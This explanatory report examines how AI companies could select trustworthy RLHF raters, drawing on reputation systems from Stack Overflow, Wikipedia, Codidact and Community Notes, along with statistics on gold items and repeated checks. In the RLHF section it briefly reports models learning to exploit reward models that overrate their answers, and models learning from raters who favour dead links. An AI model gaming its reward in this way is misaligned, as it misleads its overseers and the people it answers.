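# Recruiting AI feedback raters through earned privileges and reputation

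## What AI feedback raters do and what makes one trustworthy

AI companies train and check their language models partly on human judgments. The people who make these judgments are called labelers, annotators or evaluators, and this report calls them all raters. Some read two answers that a model has written to the same question and pick the better one. Others score single answers or describe what is wrong with them. Some raters rush, guess or have a chatbot do the work, and an employer who sees only their choices has trouble telling them from careful raters.

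Question-and-answer sites and wikis have faced a similar problem for years, because almost anyone can sign up and contribute. Many of them use an earned-privilege system. The site records how well each contributor performs, and contributors gain powers in steps for a good record and can lose them for a bad one. Each step is a level with an entry threshold and a set of powers. On the programming site Stack Overflow, for example, members gain editing and moderating rights as they earn reputation points. The question is whether the same method can pick out reliable raters for AI, both for routine chatbot training and for the harder job of supervising AI work that no person could fully check alone.

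### From a judgment to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a record of raters' past preferences to train a model towards outputs that people would probably prefer. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the method relies on preferences because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

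*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. The three steps of RLHF proper came next. In the first, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced several hundred thousand comparisons.

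The next step turns those comparisons into a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a number. The developers fit it so that the gap between two answers' numbers predicts which one a rater would choose:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

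Fitting adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one. In the example, a rater who picks A widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave B. A rater who picks B narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model gave A. If A is the better answer, one careless choice of B therefore cancels nearly three careful choices of A.

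In the last step, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. No person looks at these answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model strays far from its starting point, because the model also learns to give answers that the reward model overrates. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this effect at Anthropic. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a language model against one, and also scored its answers with the other. The two scores matched early in training, but a gap later grew between them, with the reward model not used in training giving the lower scores.

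The feedback can come from a small group of people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. At one point in Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. That is about 4% each on average, which is a lot of influence for one untested person.

### The job today

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, draws on internal documents to describe an OpenAI programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what that user has asked about before. The rater writes down what the user seems to want before rating and critiquing a set of ChatGPT's answers. Under the instruction guide, an excellent answer grasps the user's intent, helps accurately and sounds "appropriately warm". Raters also mark down flattery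 and answers in which the chatbot passes for a person. Few of these judgments can be checked against an answer key. Careful raters can disagree about how much warmth is appropriate, and they can't ask the user.

Other OpenAI projects can have more than ten thousand contractors, according to a document described in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). No research team can read the work of that many people, so some contractors review the work of others. Among other things, they look for raters who pass off a chatbot's output as their own judgment. Several people have been fired for this.

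AI companies often buy this labour from contracting firms. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) lists Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, some for hundreds of dollars an hour. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages roughly $133 a day each.

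*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature from 凤凰网, gives an account by Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer, of how Mercor hired her. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her CV. A few weeks later she received an offer, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for judging an answer. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the results. The project stopped two days after she started. Her next offer left 45 minutes between signing the contract and the induction call.

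None of the entry checks in Katya's account measured how well she judges a chatbot's answers. The firms do score people once they are working, but workers can see little of how the scoring works. In an investigation for The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, Josh Dzieza described each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Turnover is another difficulty. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter whose account appears in Longreads (2026), counted seven projects on four platforms that hired and fired her between February and April 2026. Lambert says preference data is typically delivered over a six-week contract, with the early weeks spent on calibration and much of the early data thrown away. A track record that restarts with each contract would leave very little time to separate good raters from bad ones.

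### Two hiring policies from 2022

The InstructGPT and Anthropic papers came out within weeks of each other, and the two teams made nearly opposite choices about whom to trust.

OpenAI tested whether candidate raters agreed with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a grade of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

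It is hard to tell what the screening achieved. The raters who passed agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, from the same vendors but unscreened, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening may still have worked, since the team wanted people alert to the sensitivities of different groups, and such people may well disagree more. The 75% cutoff was also demanding, given that researchers on an earlier text summarisation project had agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Both groups of raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. But Ouyang and colleagues did not make the comparison an employer would most like to see, which would have required training a second model on the unscreened group's judgments.

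Anthropic's team chose raters for their writing and did not filter by agreement. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations with a chatbot would also judge its answers well, and writing was easier to spot-check than judgment. They reviewed their most prolific workers on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, kept those with sophisticated and varied dialogues, and banned a small number whose data was very poor. Beyond that, they relied on the variety of the data and the wisdom of the crowd. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

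Bai and colleagues called that figure poor, and suspected that the sample was poor too. Yet the choices of their largest reward model, fitted to these same workers' judgments, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers' own did. One would expect this if many of the workers' errors were independent, because fitting a model to thousands of judgments averages out independent errors, though not errors that most raters share. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that led nowhere, even though the team had told them that "lying isn't helpful". A link takes seconds to check, but an expert may need days to find a subtle mistake in a proof or a large program, and may never find it. If all the raters miss such a mistake, the model will learn that it is acceptable.

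Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. A rater might read another model's critique of an answer before judging it, or judge a debate in which two models attack each other's claims. The rater still makes the final judgment but relies on machine help to reach it, so employers need to look for a different skill, the ability to tell when that help is misleading.

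Some teams did more than test raters once at entry. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects in which researchers evaluated their raters' performance and picked the best, such as those with high agreement, as "super raters". This is an earned-privilege system with two levels.

### Trustworthy for what?

Whether 63% agreement is a bad result depends on the role the raters were meant to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three such roles. In the first, extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. If a designer thinks a rater got one wrong, the designer can overrule it. In the second, evidence, raters know something the designers don't, either about the facts (is this medication dose right?) or about what a community thinks (do people find this lyric offensive?), so a designer who ignores them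 loses information. In the third, authority, raters have a say because of who they are. They act like a small legislature chosen to represent the public, and can settle a question that has no correct answer, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy.

A test that finds good raters for one role can be useless or harmful for another. The table mostly follows Coyne, but the verified answers in the second row are an addition.

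| What the rater is for | Who is trustworthy | Tests that fit | Tests that mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Someone who decides as they would | Agreement with the designers' own answers | Resemblance to the general public |
| Evidence about facts | Someone who knows the subject | Expertise, agreement among raters, independently verified answers | Agreement with designers who know less |
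| Evidence about a community's views | A member of a representative pool, or a good reader of public opinion | Match between the pool and the community | Agreement with designers or with other raters |
| Authority | A member of a randomly drawn, representative group | A fair draw | Agreement with designers or with other raters |

Coyne thinks InstructGPT used raters to extend its makers' own judgment, and they wrote openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He thinks Anthropic's project instead treated raters' judgments as evidence. On that reading, the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers isn't a fault in itself, since nobody had asked the crowdworkers to copy the researchers. That much disagreement would still be worrying on a factual question, such as whether a link is dead, because at most one side can be right. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions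 explain some of the disagreement in the field. OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whose idea of harmless they should apply.

Authority is the hardest of the three roles to take seriously at present. Raters answer to the company that pays for their work, so it is odd to say they have authority over it. Coyne replies that organisations can hand decisions to bodies at arm's length, as governments do with independent agencies. That works in principle, but a contractor who has monitoring software on her laptop and doesn't know who the client is has no comparable independence. Coyne does rule out a company removing raters for disagreeing with it and then presenting those who remain as the voice of the public.

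Raters in any role may give ratings that don't reflect a stable opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is true of many ratings, because people asked to judge something unfamiliar make up an answer on the spot and might give a different one next month. In tests on two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. So the rule for which raters to keep can determine what the model learns. Consistency seems like the least an employer should ask of a rater, but it doesn't guarantee much. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check while answering a different question from a colleague who reads it as "emotionally supportive".

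An earned-privilege system promotes people for performing well against some standard. It suits extension, where the designers supply the standard, and factual questions, where answers can be checked against the facts. It could perhaps find people who are good at reading public opinion, if someone tested their guesses against surveys. It can't produce a representative assembly, because people promoted on merit are not a random sample. Coyne advises splitting feedback by the kind of question and running a separate process for each. A system of levels would then need separate records too, so a rater who had earned a high level on medication doses would get no extra say over which lyrics offend people.

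## How Q&A sites and wikis grant powers, and whom they select

Stack Overflow, the best-known site with levels, grants its general powers based on a single reputation total for each member. That total counts everything from answers about databases to corrected spelling. An upvote on a question or answer gives its author 10 points, and a downvote takes away 2. Downvoting an answer also takes 1 point from the voter, which discourages careless downvotes. The person who asked a question can accept one answer, which gives its author 15 more points. A suggested edit earns 2 points if reviewers approve it.

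These powers arrive at fixed totals. The table gives the main ones and the changes that the company has made since 2025.

| Points | Power | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to upvote, 125 to downvote | Vote on other people's posts | Still needed for ordinary votes, but newcomers now get "free votes" |
| 20 | Talk in public chat rooms | Open to all registered users |
| 50 | Comment on anyone's post | Open to all registered users |
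| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts without review | Still applies |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen questions | Still applies |
| 10,000 | See deleted posts and use moderator tools | Still applies |
| 20,000 | "Trusted user", with wider powers to delete and edit | Still applies |

Stack Overflow's *Vote Early, Vote Often* (2010) explains why the company tied powers to votes: "Voting is how site leadership forms." Members whose posts readers like gain the power to edit, close and moderate everyone else's.

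Point thresholds only work if enough members can meet them, so young sites in the same network set them lower. Voting to close a question requires 1 point during a site's private trial, 500 during its public trial and 3,000 once the site is established. When the thresholds go up, members who no longer qualify lose the power. A new programme for AI raters would face the same shortage, since nobody has a record on the first day.

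Members who do one task well still have to learn the next. In Stack Overflow's early years, members crossed a threshold without any notice and started using their new powers at once. They usually meant well, but sometimes used the powers in ways the site discouraged. To fix this, the site's *Membership Has Its Privileges* announced a written guide for each power and an automatic message that congratulates the member and links to the guide.

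### What the points measure

An upvote adds 10 points and a downvote removes 2, so authors gain points on average as long as more than one vote in six is an upvote. A member who gets as many downvotes as upvotes gains an average of 4 points per vote, and reaches the 2,000 points needed to edit other people's posts after about 500 votes. A member who gets only upvotes earns the same power after 200.

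Awarding 10 points for each correct choice and deducting 2 for each wrong one would be useless for AI feedback. A rater who tosses a coin to choose between two answers picks the better one half the time, and so would eventually pass every threshold.

In *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?*, Wang, German and colleagues traced where members' points came from. Using the site's public records up to March 2017, they studied 93,053 members who had at least 1,000 points and had belonged for more than a year. They found that 78.5% had earned the majority of their points from upvotes on answers, but 13.8% had earned the majority from upvotes on questions. One member with 1,926 points had asked three questions and answered one, and a single question supplied 92% of the total. A good question is useful to other programmers, but it is weak evidence that the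 asker could have answered it.

The problem was worse among members with fewer points. In a sample of 50,000 members with between 100 and 1,000 points, 22% earned most of their points from questions. The problem may well be worse now, because Stack Overflow has since raised the value of an upvote on a question from 5 points to 10. A member with equal numbers of upvotes on questions and answers used to get a third of those points from the questions and now gets half.

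Points from answers were very uneven too. The median member had written 60 answers. For the median member, 35% of answers earned nothing, the best answer earned 12% of their points, and the best five earned 29%. In one extreme case, a member got 72% of their 1,156 points from one answer with 84 upvotes. Of this member's nine answers, three had no upvotes and two had one each. An answer to a basic question that many people search for can get far more votes than an answer to a hard question that few people ever have.

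Wang and colleagues propose a different measure, the v-index, which is the largest number v such that a member has v answers with at least v upvotes each. A single lucky hit can't produce a high v-index. The member with nine answers would score at most 4, however popular the best answer became. The v-index still depends on popularity, though, and had a correlation of 0.80 with members' total upvotes.

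The study shows that members reach the same reputation total in different ways, but it did not test their expertise, so it can't show how often members with high totals give wrong answers. It also found that the share of points from answers rises with reputation, up to about 40,000 points, which makes a very high total easier to interpret than one just over 1,000.

Even a reputation total earned by answering questions may be a poor guide to someone's knowledge of a particular subject. *Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow* (2019) looked at questions that attracted links to the reference manual for Android, Google's phone system. The people who asked them had a median reputation of 1,063.5, against 86 for the people who asked the other questions in the sample. The researchers read the questions and found that many of these askers were experts in something else, often Apple's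 rival system, but beginners in Android.

Luck also affects who earns points. Jiang (2025), in *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions*, took 12,182 members who had recently posted an acceptable answer and gave a random half one anonymous upvote each. The vote raised a member's chance of answering again by about 15%, and the difference lasted for at least four months. The quality of later answers stayed about the same. So a member who happens to get an early vote will write more answers than an equally able member who doesn't, and will probably earn more points.

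To cast these votes, Jiang opened several accounts and answered programming questions until each account had earned the power to upvote. Jiang took care to follow the site's policies, but people who don't could do the same. A points threshold slows down one person trying to gather several votes, but it can't establish that each account belongs to a different person. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) describes members who exploit the system, for instance by forming rings that vote for each other's posts.

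### Opening the lower levels

Stack Overflow has since removed or softened several of its lowest thresholds. It dropped the 50-point requirement for comments in October 2025, according to the company's *A new look for comments* (2025). It also introduced free votes for everyone that autumn, after an experiment, and then opened its chat rooms (Stack Overflow, 2026). The company explains its reasons in *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025). It says reputation gates were once a practical defence against spam but now keep out people the site wants, because newcomers have to ask or answer something and then wait for points before joining in.

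Free votes let newcomers vote before they reach the usual 15 or 125 points, and are also meant as practice. When it announced them, Stack Overflow (2025) said it believed they were among the most effective ways to get new users to come back. The announcement has no figures on whether newcomers vote as well as established members do, or on how many of the new votes are fraudulent.

Fraud figures alone would be hard to interpret, because Stack Overflow was strengthening its other defences during the same months. Its *Community Products roadmap update, July 2025* (2025) describes a review of the reputation gates alongside work on detecting Sybil accounts (multiple accounts that one person or group secretly runs), which the company calls sock puppets. By November it had also upgraded its systems to check all new posts for spam. If fraud stayed low after the thresholds changed, the old thresholds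 might have been unnecessary, or the new detectors might have been catching what those thresholds used to stop.

Reddit is similarly giving less weight to account age and to karma, its version of reputation points, because they shut out many genuine newcomers, according to Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* (2026). The site will rely more on automated systems that detect abuse.

The thresholds that Stack Overflow relaxed mainly kept out spammers. A newcomer can now comment on an answer but still can't rewrite it without review. A system of levels for AI raters could make the same distinction, admitting people through identity checks and short tests and requiring a track record only for powers that affect other people's work. The case for openness is weaker for AI raters, however, because a company that pays them can more easily turn some away. Stack Overflow badly needs newcomers, since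 its monthly number of new questions had fallen by more than 99% from its 2014 peak by June 2026.

Codidact is a much smaller network of question-and-answer sites. Its electrical engineering community was running in a start-up mode that let every newcomer post and vote widely, to help the site get going. One user exploited this to commit voting fraud. The administrators cancelled the votes and ended the start-up mode, after which new members could vote only on answers to their own questions. One incident in a small community doesn't show how common such fraud is, but it does suggest that a site should plan when to end its start-up rules before somebody abuses them.

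### A separate record for each power

Codidact's designers began with levels in a fixed order, like Stack Overflow's. To reach the third level, a member needed 50 accepted flags (reports of problem posts), 50 accepted edits and 15 well-received questions or answers. That level unlocked the powers to edit posts directly, vote to close questions and create tags, all at once. One designer later wondered what flags and edits had to do with each other, and proposed that members earn each power separately.

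Under that plan, anyone can suggest an edit, and members gain the right to edit directly if reviewers keep accepting their suggestions. To handle other people's flags, a member needs a strong record of raising flags and a reasonable record of posts. Codidact told its members in *Coming soon* that abilities would depend on what they had done in related areas, so one answer that hit the "Reddit jackpot" would no longer earn its writer unrelated powers. Moderators can still grant an ability directly to a promising newcomer or take an ability away from a member.

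The plan also replaced totals with scores that reflect how often a member's work succeeds. Its author wanted a score that nobody could push to 0.9 with a single accepted edit. A simple way to get this property is to start every record with two imaginary acceptances and two imaginary rejections:

score = (accepted + 2) / (accepted + rejected + 4)

One accepted edit and no rejections give a score of 3/5, or 0.60. Fifty accepted edits and no rejections give 52/54, or 0.96. Five hundred of each give exactly 0.50. A rater who chose by coin toss would eventually pass every reputation threshold on Stack Overflow, but would stay near 0.50 on this score however many comparisons they completed.

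A separate record for each subject contains less evidence than a combined one. Suppose an employer has checked 100 of a rater's judgments and found 80 correct. The margin of error on that 80% is about 8 percentage points either way. If the 100 judgments cover five subjects equally, the employer has only 20 for each, and a score of 80% in one subject has a margin of about 18 points, which is too wide to separate a good rater from a mediocre one. An employer who wants separate records therefore has to check more work or settle for a few broad categories.

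Codidact's approach works best where the earlier task closely resembles the later power. Suggesting an edit, for example, takes nearly the same skill as making one. Comparing two chatbot answers is less similar to reviewing another rater's comparisons, because a reviewer also has to recognise reasonable disagreement and spot work that a chatbot did.

### Wikipedia: counting edits and reading them

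Wikipedia grants its lower levels of access automatically. On the English-language edition, an account that is four days old and has made ten edits can create articles and change lightly protected pages. After 30 days and 500 edits, it can also edit some of the most disputed pages. The software counts edits regardless of content, so correcting a comma counts as much as adding a researched paragraph. The waiting periods deter impatient vandals but do almost nothing to identify good editors.

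People decide who gets the higher powers. An administrator looks at an editor's history before granting a tool such as rollback, which undoes a run of edits with one click. Administrators can delete pages, protect them from changes and block users. They are experienced editors, and other editors choose them through a public discussion or an election. People who read a candidate's history can notice things that a count leaves out, such as how the candidate behaves in an argument. But reviewing each candidate takes many volunteer hours. A company with ten thousand contractors would have to pay for those hours, and could probably afford them only for the few raters it wanted to put in charge of others.

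In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, Adler and de Alfaro proposed a score meant to provide some of the benefit of human review without using reviewers, votes or comments. Authors gain reputation when later authors preserve their edits, and lose it when others soon undo them. They suggested that Wikipedia could use the score to flag new edits by authors with low reputations, or to keep those authors from editing controversial pages.

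A later system, WikiTrust, builds on the same idea, and de Alfaro, Pye and Adler, in *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust*, set out the comparison behind it. Take three versions of an article: i from before the edit, j from just after it, and k from some time later. Let d stand for the amount of text that differs between two versions. The edit was good if

d(i, k) > d(j, k)

An edit's score measures how much closer it brought the article to a later version. Suppose the old version differs from the later one by 100 words, and the edited version differs from it by 40. The edit moved the article 60 words closer. The score is that distance divided by the size of the edit, so if the editor changed 80 words, the score is 60/80, or 0.75. Scores range from −1 for an edit that others completely undo to +1 for one they keep in full.

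Adler and de Alfaro tested their reputation score on the entire French and Italian Wikipedias, which then had a combined 691,551 pages and about 5.6 million revisions. Later editors were more likely than average to undo changes by low-reputation authors, and human judges were more likely than average to rate those changes as poor. The human judgments are the better evidence. Past reversals might predict future ones simply because some people keep starting disputes, but that wouldn't explain why independent readers also thought less of their work.

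Whether an edit survives depends partly on the page it is on. A false statement may last for years on a page that nobody reads, and a correct one may be removed from a disputed page within minutes. A fair score would have to allow for how hard it is to make an edit last on a given page, just as a fair score for raters would have to allow for how hard their questions were. Edit survival still has an advantage over votes, because the judges are people who went on to work on the same text and had to decide whether to keep what was there.

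### Community Notes: judging before writing

Contributors to Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, do the work closest to an AI rater's, because they start by judging what others have written. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts that may mislead, and others rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. An algorithm publishes a note if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it.

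*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors gain and lose the right to write notes. Since September 2022, newcomers have had to rate notes before they can write any. Their Rating Impact score rises when a rating matches the final verdict on a note and falls when it contradicts that verdict. They can start writing once the score reaches a set minimum. Writers have a second score for their own notes, and they lose the right to submit new ones if at least three of their last five are judged "not helpful".

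This makes demotion much quicker than on Stack Overflow. A Community Notes writer with years of good work can lose the right to write after three bad notes. A Stack Overflow member with 20,000 points would need 9,000 downvotes, and no upvotes, to fall to 2,000, the threshold for editing rights. A short window catches a writer who has become careless or sold the account, but it can also demote a decent writer through bad luck. If each of the writer's notes has an independent 20% chance of a "not helpful" verdict, about one in 17 runs of five notes will contain three or more such verdicts.

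The weakness of Rating Impact is that the verdict comes from other contributors' ratings, not from a fact-checker. The score therefore measures how well a contributor matches the group's verdict. This goes together with good judgment when the verdict is right, but when it is wrong, a contributor who saw the mistake loses points and one who guessed what everybody else would say gains them. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that contributors in the minority moved towards the majority after the rule came in.

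### What changes when the contributors are AI raters

Each of these scores has a rough equivalent for AI raters.

| Score | What it mostly measures | Equivalent for an AI rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow's points | Popularity and activity | Other raters' approval of the rater's written critiques |
| Wikipedia's edit count | Activity | The number of comparisons completed |
| Edit survival | Acceptance by later editors, which often goes with correctness | How often later reviewers uphold the rater's judgments |
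| Rating Impact | Conformity, and correctness when the verdict is right | How often the rater agrees with the group's final choice |
| Codidact's ability scores | Success at one kind of task, as reviewers see it | The share of judgments upheld, counted separately for each kind of task |

An employer can't simply copy the score that looks best, because the sites depend on conditions that AI rating mostly lacks. Their contributors are volunteers, and recognition seems to matter more to them than power. Jiang used the results of the upvote experiment to model why people answer questions, then simulated the site without each motive. Removing the new powers left 84% as many contributors, while removing recognition left 26%. The simulations mostly concern newer and less active members.

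Contractors come for the pay. A new power is likely to attract them only if it brings a higher rate, steadier work or more interesting tasks. Money would also make cheating more tempting. Losing a level may leave a rater unable to pay the rent, which is more serious than losing editing rights on Stack Overflow, where members take part as a hobby. Raters therefore have a strong reason to find out what raises their score and do exactly that, whether or not it helps the model.

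The public does much of the checking on these sites. Anyone can read an old answer on Stack Overflow and vote it down, and anyone can look through an article's history on Wikipedia. X publishes the full record of Community Notes ratings, which let outside researchers study the effects of Rating Impact. Raters on OpenAI's Project Lily read real people's conversations with ChatGPT, which the company can't put online, so only people under contract can check the work, and every check costs money.

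The sites also let contributors see how their work turned out. A programmer can run the code in an answer to see whether it works. An edit survives or disappears, and a note usually gets a verdict if enough people rate it. A rater's comparison helps train a reward model, along with thousands of others, and nothing that happens afterwards shows whether that one choice was right. If the finished chatbot gives bad advice, its developers can't easily trace the advice to a particular rater. To check raters' choices, an employer has to have experts judge a sample again or mix in gold items, which are tasks with a trusted answer. Neither method helps much when careful people reasonably disagree about the answer.

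In other ways, the employer has an advantage over the sites. Members of Stack Overflow choose which questions to answer, so two members with the same score may have done work of very different difficulty. An employer can make raters' records comparable by assigning tasks at random. It can also give ten raters the same task and hide their choices from each other, whereas later voters on a public site can see earlier votes and may follow them. Finally, the employer can verify each rater's identity before paying them, which makes Sybil accounts harder to run, though a rater can still lend an account to someone else.

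## Scoring a rater with and without an answer key

The simplest way to score a rater is for the employer to count how many gold items the rater gets right. Gold items are questions whose correct answer is already known, such as a comparison in which one response gives a wrong medication dose. Luck affects the count, so a short test lets some weak raters through.

Suppose strong raters are right on 85% of items and weak raters on 65%. The test has 20 gold items and the pass mark is 16. A rater with accuracy p passes with probability

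P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k from 16 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 20 items right. The result is about 83% for strong raters and 12% for weak ones. If 100 of each apply, 83 strong and 12 weak raters pass, so a pool that was half strong becomes about 87% strong. The employer has also turned away 17 strong raters.

If only one applicant in five is strong, the share of strong raters among those who pass the same test drops to 64%. Raising the pass mark to 18 keeps out nearly all the weak raters but also rejects 60% of the strong ones. A longer test avoids this trade-off, but someone has to write the extra items and be sure of the answers. With 100 gold items and a pass mark of 75, more than 99% of strong raters pass and only about 2% of weak ones do.

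Check items also have to look like the rest of the work. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, hid five of them in a questionnaire about mobile phones. Two were sums, such as 17 − 12. Two were statements that any attentive reader would agree with, for example that a runner who finished a marathon in extreme heat is likely to be tired. The last said that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Among workers recruited without restrictions, nearly everyone got the sums right, about 40% also agreed with the two obvious statements, and fewer than 20% passed all five checks. The sums were short and full of digits, so a worker skimming the page could spot them.

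Passing the checks didn't guarantee good data either. Shimoni and Axelrod asked every question twice in different words and measured how closely each worker's two sets of answers matched. The average correlation was 0.11 for the unrestricted workers. Dropping everyone who failed the sums or the obvious statements raised it only to 0.16. An attention check can catch someone who isn't reading, but it is a poor measure of how well a person judges. For AI raters, a gold item should be a comparison of ordinary kind and difficulty with a known answer.

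### What an approval record is worth

An employer might skip the test and rely on a rater's record with earlier employers. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each employer approves or rejects a worker's finished task, and later employers can require a minimum approval rate.

More than a decade ago, as Shimoni and Axelrod recount, researchers found that workers with approval rates of at least 95% gave high-quality answers even without attention checks. The 95% cutoff became a standard recommendation. Shimoni and Axelrod surveyed 110 psychology papers from 2024 and found that almost a quarter still used it, although Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, had already noted observations that it no longer worked.

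Shimoni and Axelrod's own data, collected in 2024, support the warnings. Workers with at least 95% approval did no better on the check items than workers recruited without any requirement, and their answers were not significantly more consistent.

Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, tested a stricter rule that required more than 500 completed tasks as well as an approval rate above 95%. The survey contained 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who read both should agree with one and disagree with the other, so the two should correlate negatively. Among the 600 workers who met the rule, 26 of the 27 pairs had a significant positive correlation. Kay then removed the 61% who answered too fast, gave long runs of the same answer or ignored explicit instructions, but seven pairs still had a positive correlation. Among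 workers recruited with no requirements, a smaller share, 47%, failed these checks.

An approval rate measures how often employers refused to pay. Employers seldom refuse, so nearly everyone's rate is close to 100%, which makes it a poor guide to careful work. A richer record can still be useful. Amazon also awards an earned "Masters" qualification to workers whose performance it has analysed across many tasks, and they must keep passing its statistical monitoring to retain it. At least 90% of the Masters in Shimoni and Axelrod's main experiment passed all five checks, and the correlation between their two sets of answers averaged about 0.7. A second experiment with a different questionnaire gave similar results. However, Amazon doesn't publish its criteria, and the two experiments included only 112 Masters, who were on average more than ten years older than the other workers. So it is hard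 to know what Amazon measured that the approval rate missed.

Another option is to test workers afresh. CloudResearch, a company that helps researchers recruit online, assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers, approved about 100,000 and blocked the rest, according to Hauser and colleagues, some of whom work there. Kay got much better answers from two platforms that regularly screen their members for careless answers, CloudResearch's Connect and its rival Prolific. The expected negative correlation appeared in 21 of the 27 pairs on Connect and 23 on Prolific. Mechanical Turk has since closed to new customers, according to Prolific, which competes with it.

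### Asking an expert, or asking the same rater twice

On questions of taste, a rater who disagrees with an expert may be careless or may simply have different preferences.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, worked out how many checks an employer needs to tell the two apart. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance that the rater agrees with the expert on an item is

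P(agree with expert) = (1 + c × η) / 2

Here c depends on how often careful raters agree with the expert. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time, as they would by chance.

The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 project agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. If careful raters agree at that rate, c is 0.26. A rater who is careful on only 80% of items would then agree with the researchers 60.4% of the time. Distinguishing 63% from 60.4%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes nearly 4,000 checks on one rater.

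Liu and colleagues calculated how many checked items per rater the best possible test would need, assuming it uses the exact share of people who would prefer each answer. On three of four public preference datasets, it needed between 100 and 500 to bring errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. The researchers point out that a company that can afford hundreds of expert checks on every rater could pay the experts to do the rating instead.

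Their alternative is to give some items to the same rater twice and count how often the two choices match:

P(same choice twice) = (1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

The term δ accounts for careful raters sometimes changing their minds. If a fully careful rater repeats 95% of choices, δ is 0.1, and a rater who is careful on 80% of items repeats 86% of them. This gap of nine percentage points is much easier to detect, so about 110 repeated items are enough for the same 5% risks. The employer doesn't need an expert, and a careful rater with unusual tastes scores as well as anyone else.

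Careless raters often follow a pattern rather than answering at random, which makes repeated items less reliable for detecting them. Kay attributes the positive correlations on Mechanical Turk to workers who gave nearly the same answer to every statement. A rater who always picks the first of two answers would get a perfect score on a simple repetition test. Swapping the order of the answers the second time would catch that rater, but not one who always picks the longer answer. Repeated items also use up paid work that could have gone to new comparisons.

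### Working out accuracy from disagreements

When several raters judge the same items, their disagreements contain information about who is reliable. Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that uses this information to estimate the right answers and the raters' accuracies together, using each to improve the other. Later methods still build on it.

Suppose three raters choose between answers A and B on the same 20 items, and nobody knows which choices are right. All three agree on ten items. On the remaining ten, one rater disagrees with the other two.

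| Votes | Items | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 10 | 99% | 99% |
| Only Rater 3 disagrees | 4 | 90% | 95% |
| Only Rater 2 disagrees | 4 | 90% | 95% |
| Only Rater 1 disagrees | 2 | 64% | 28% |

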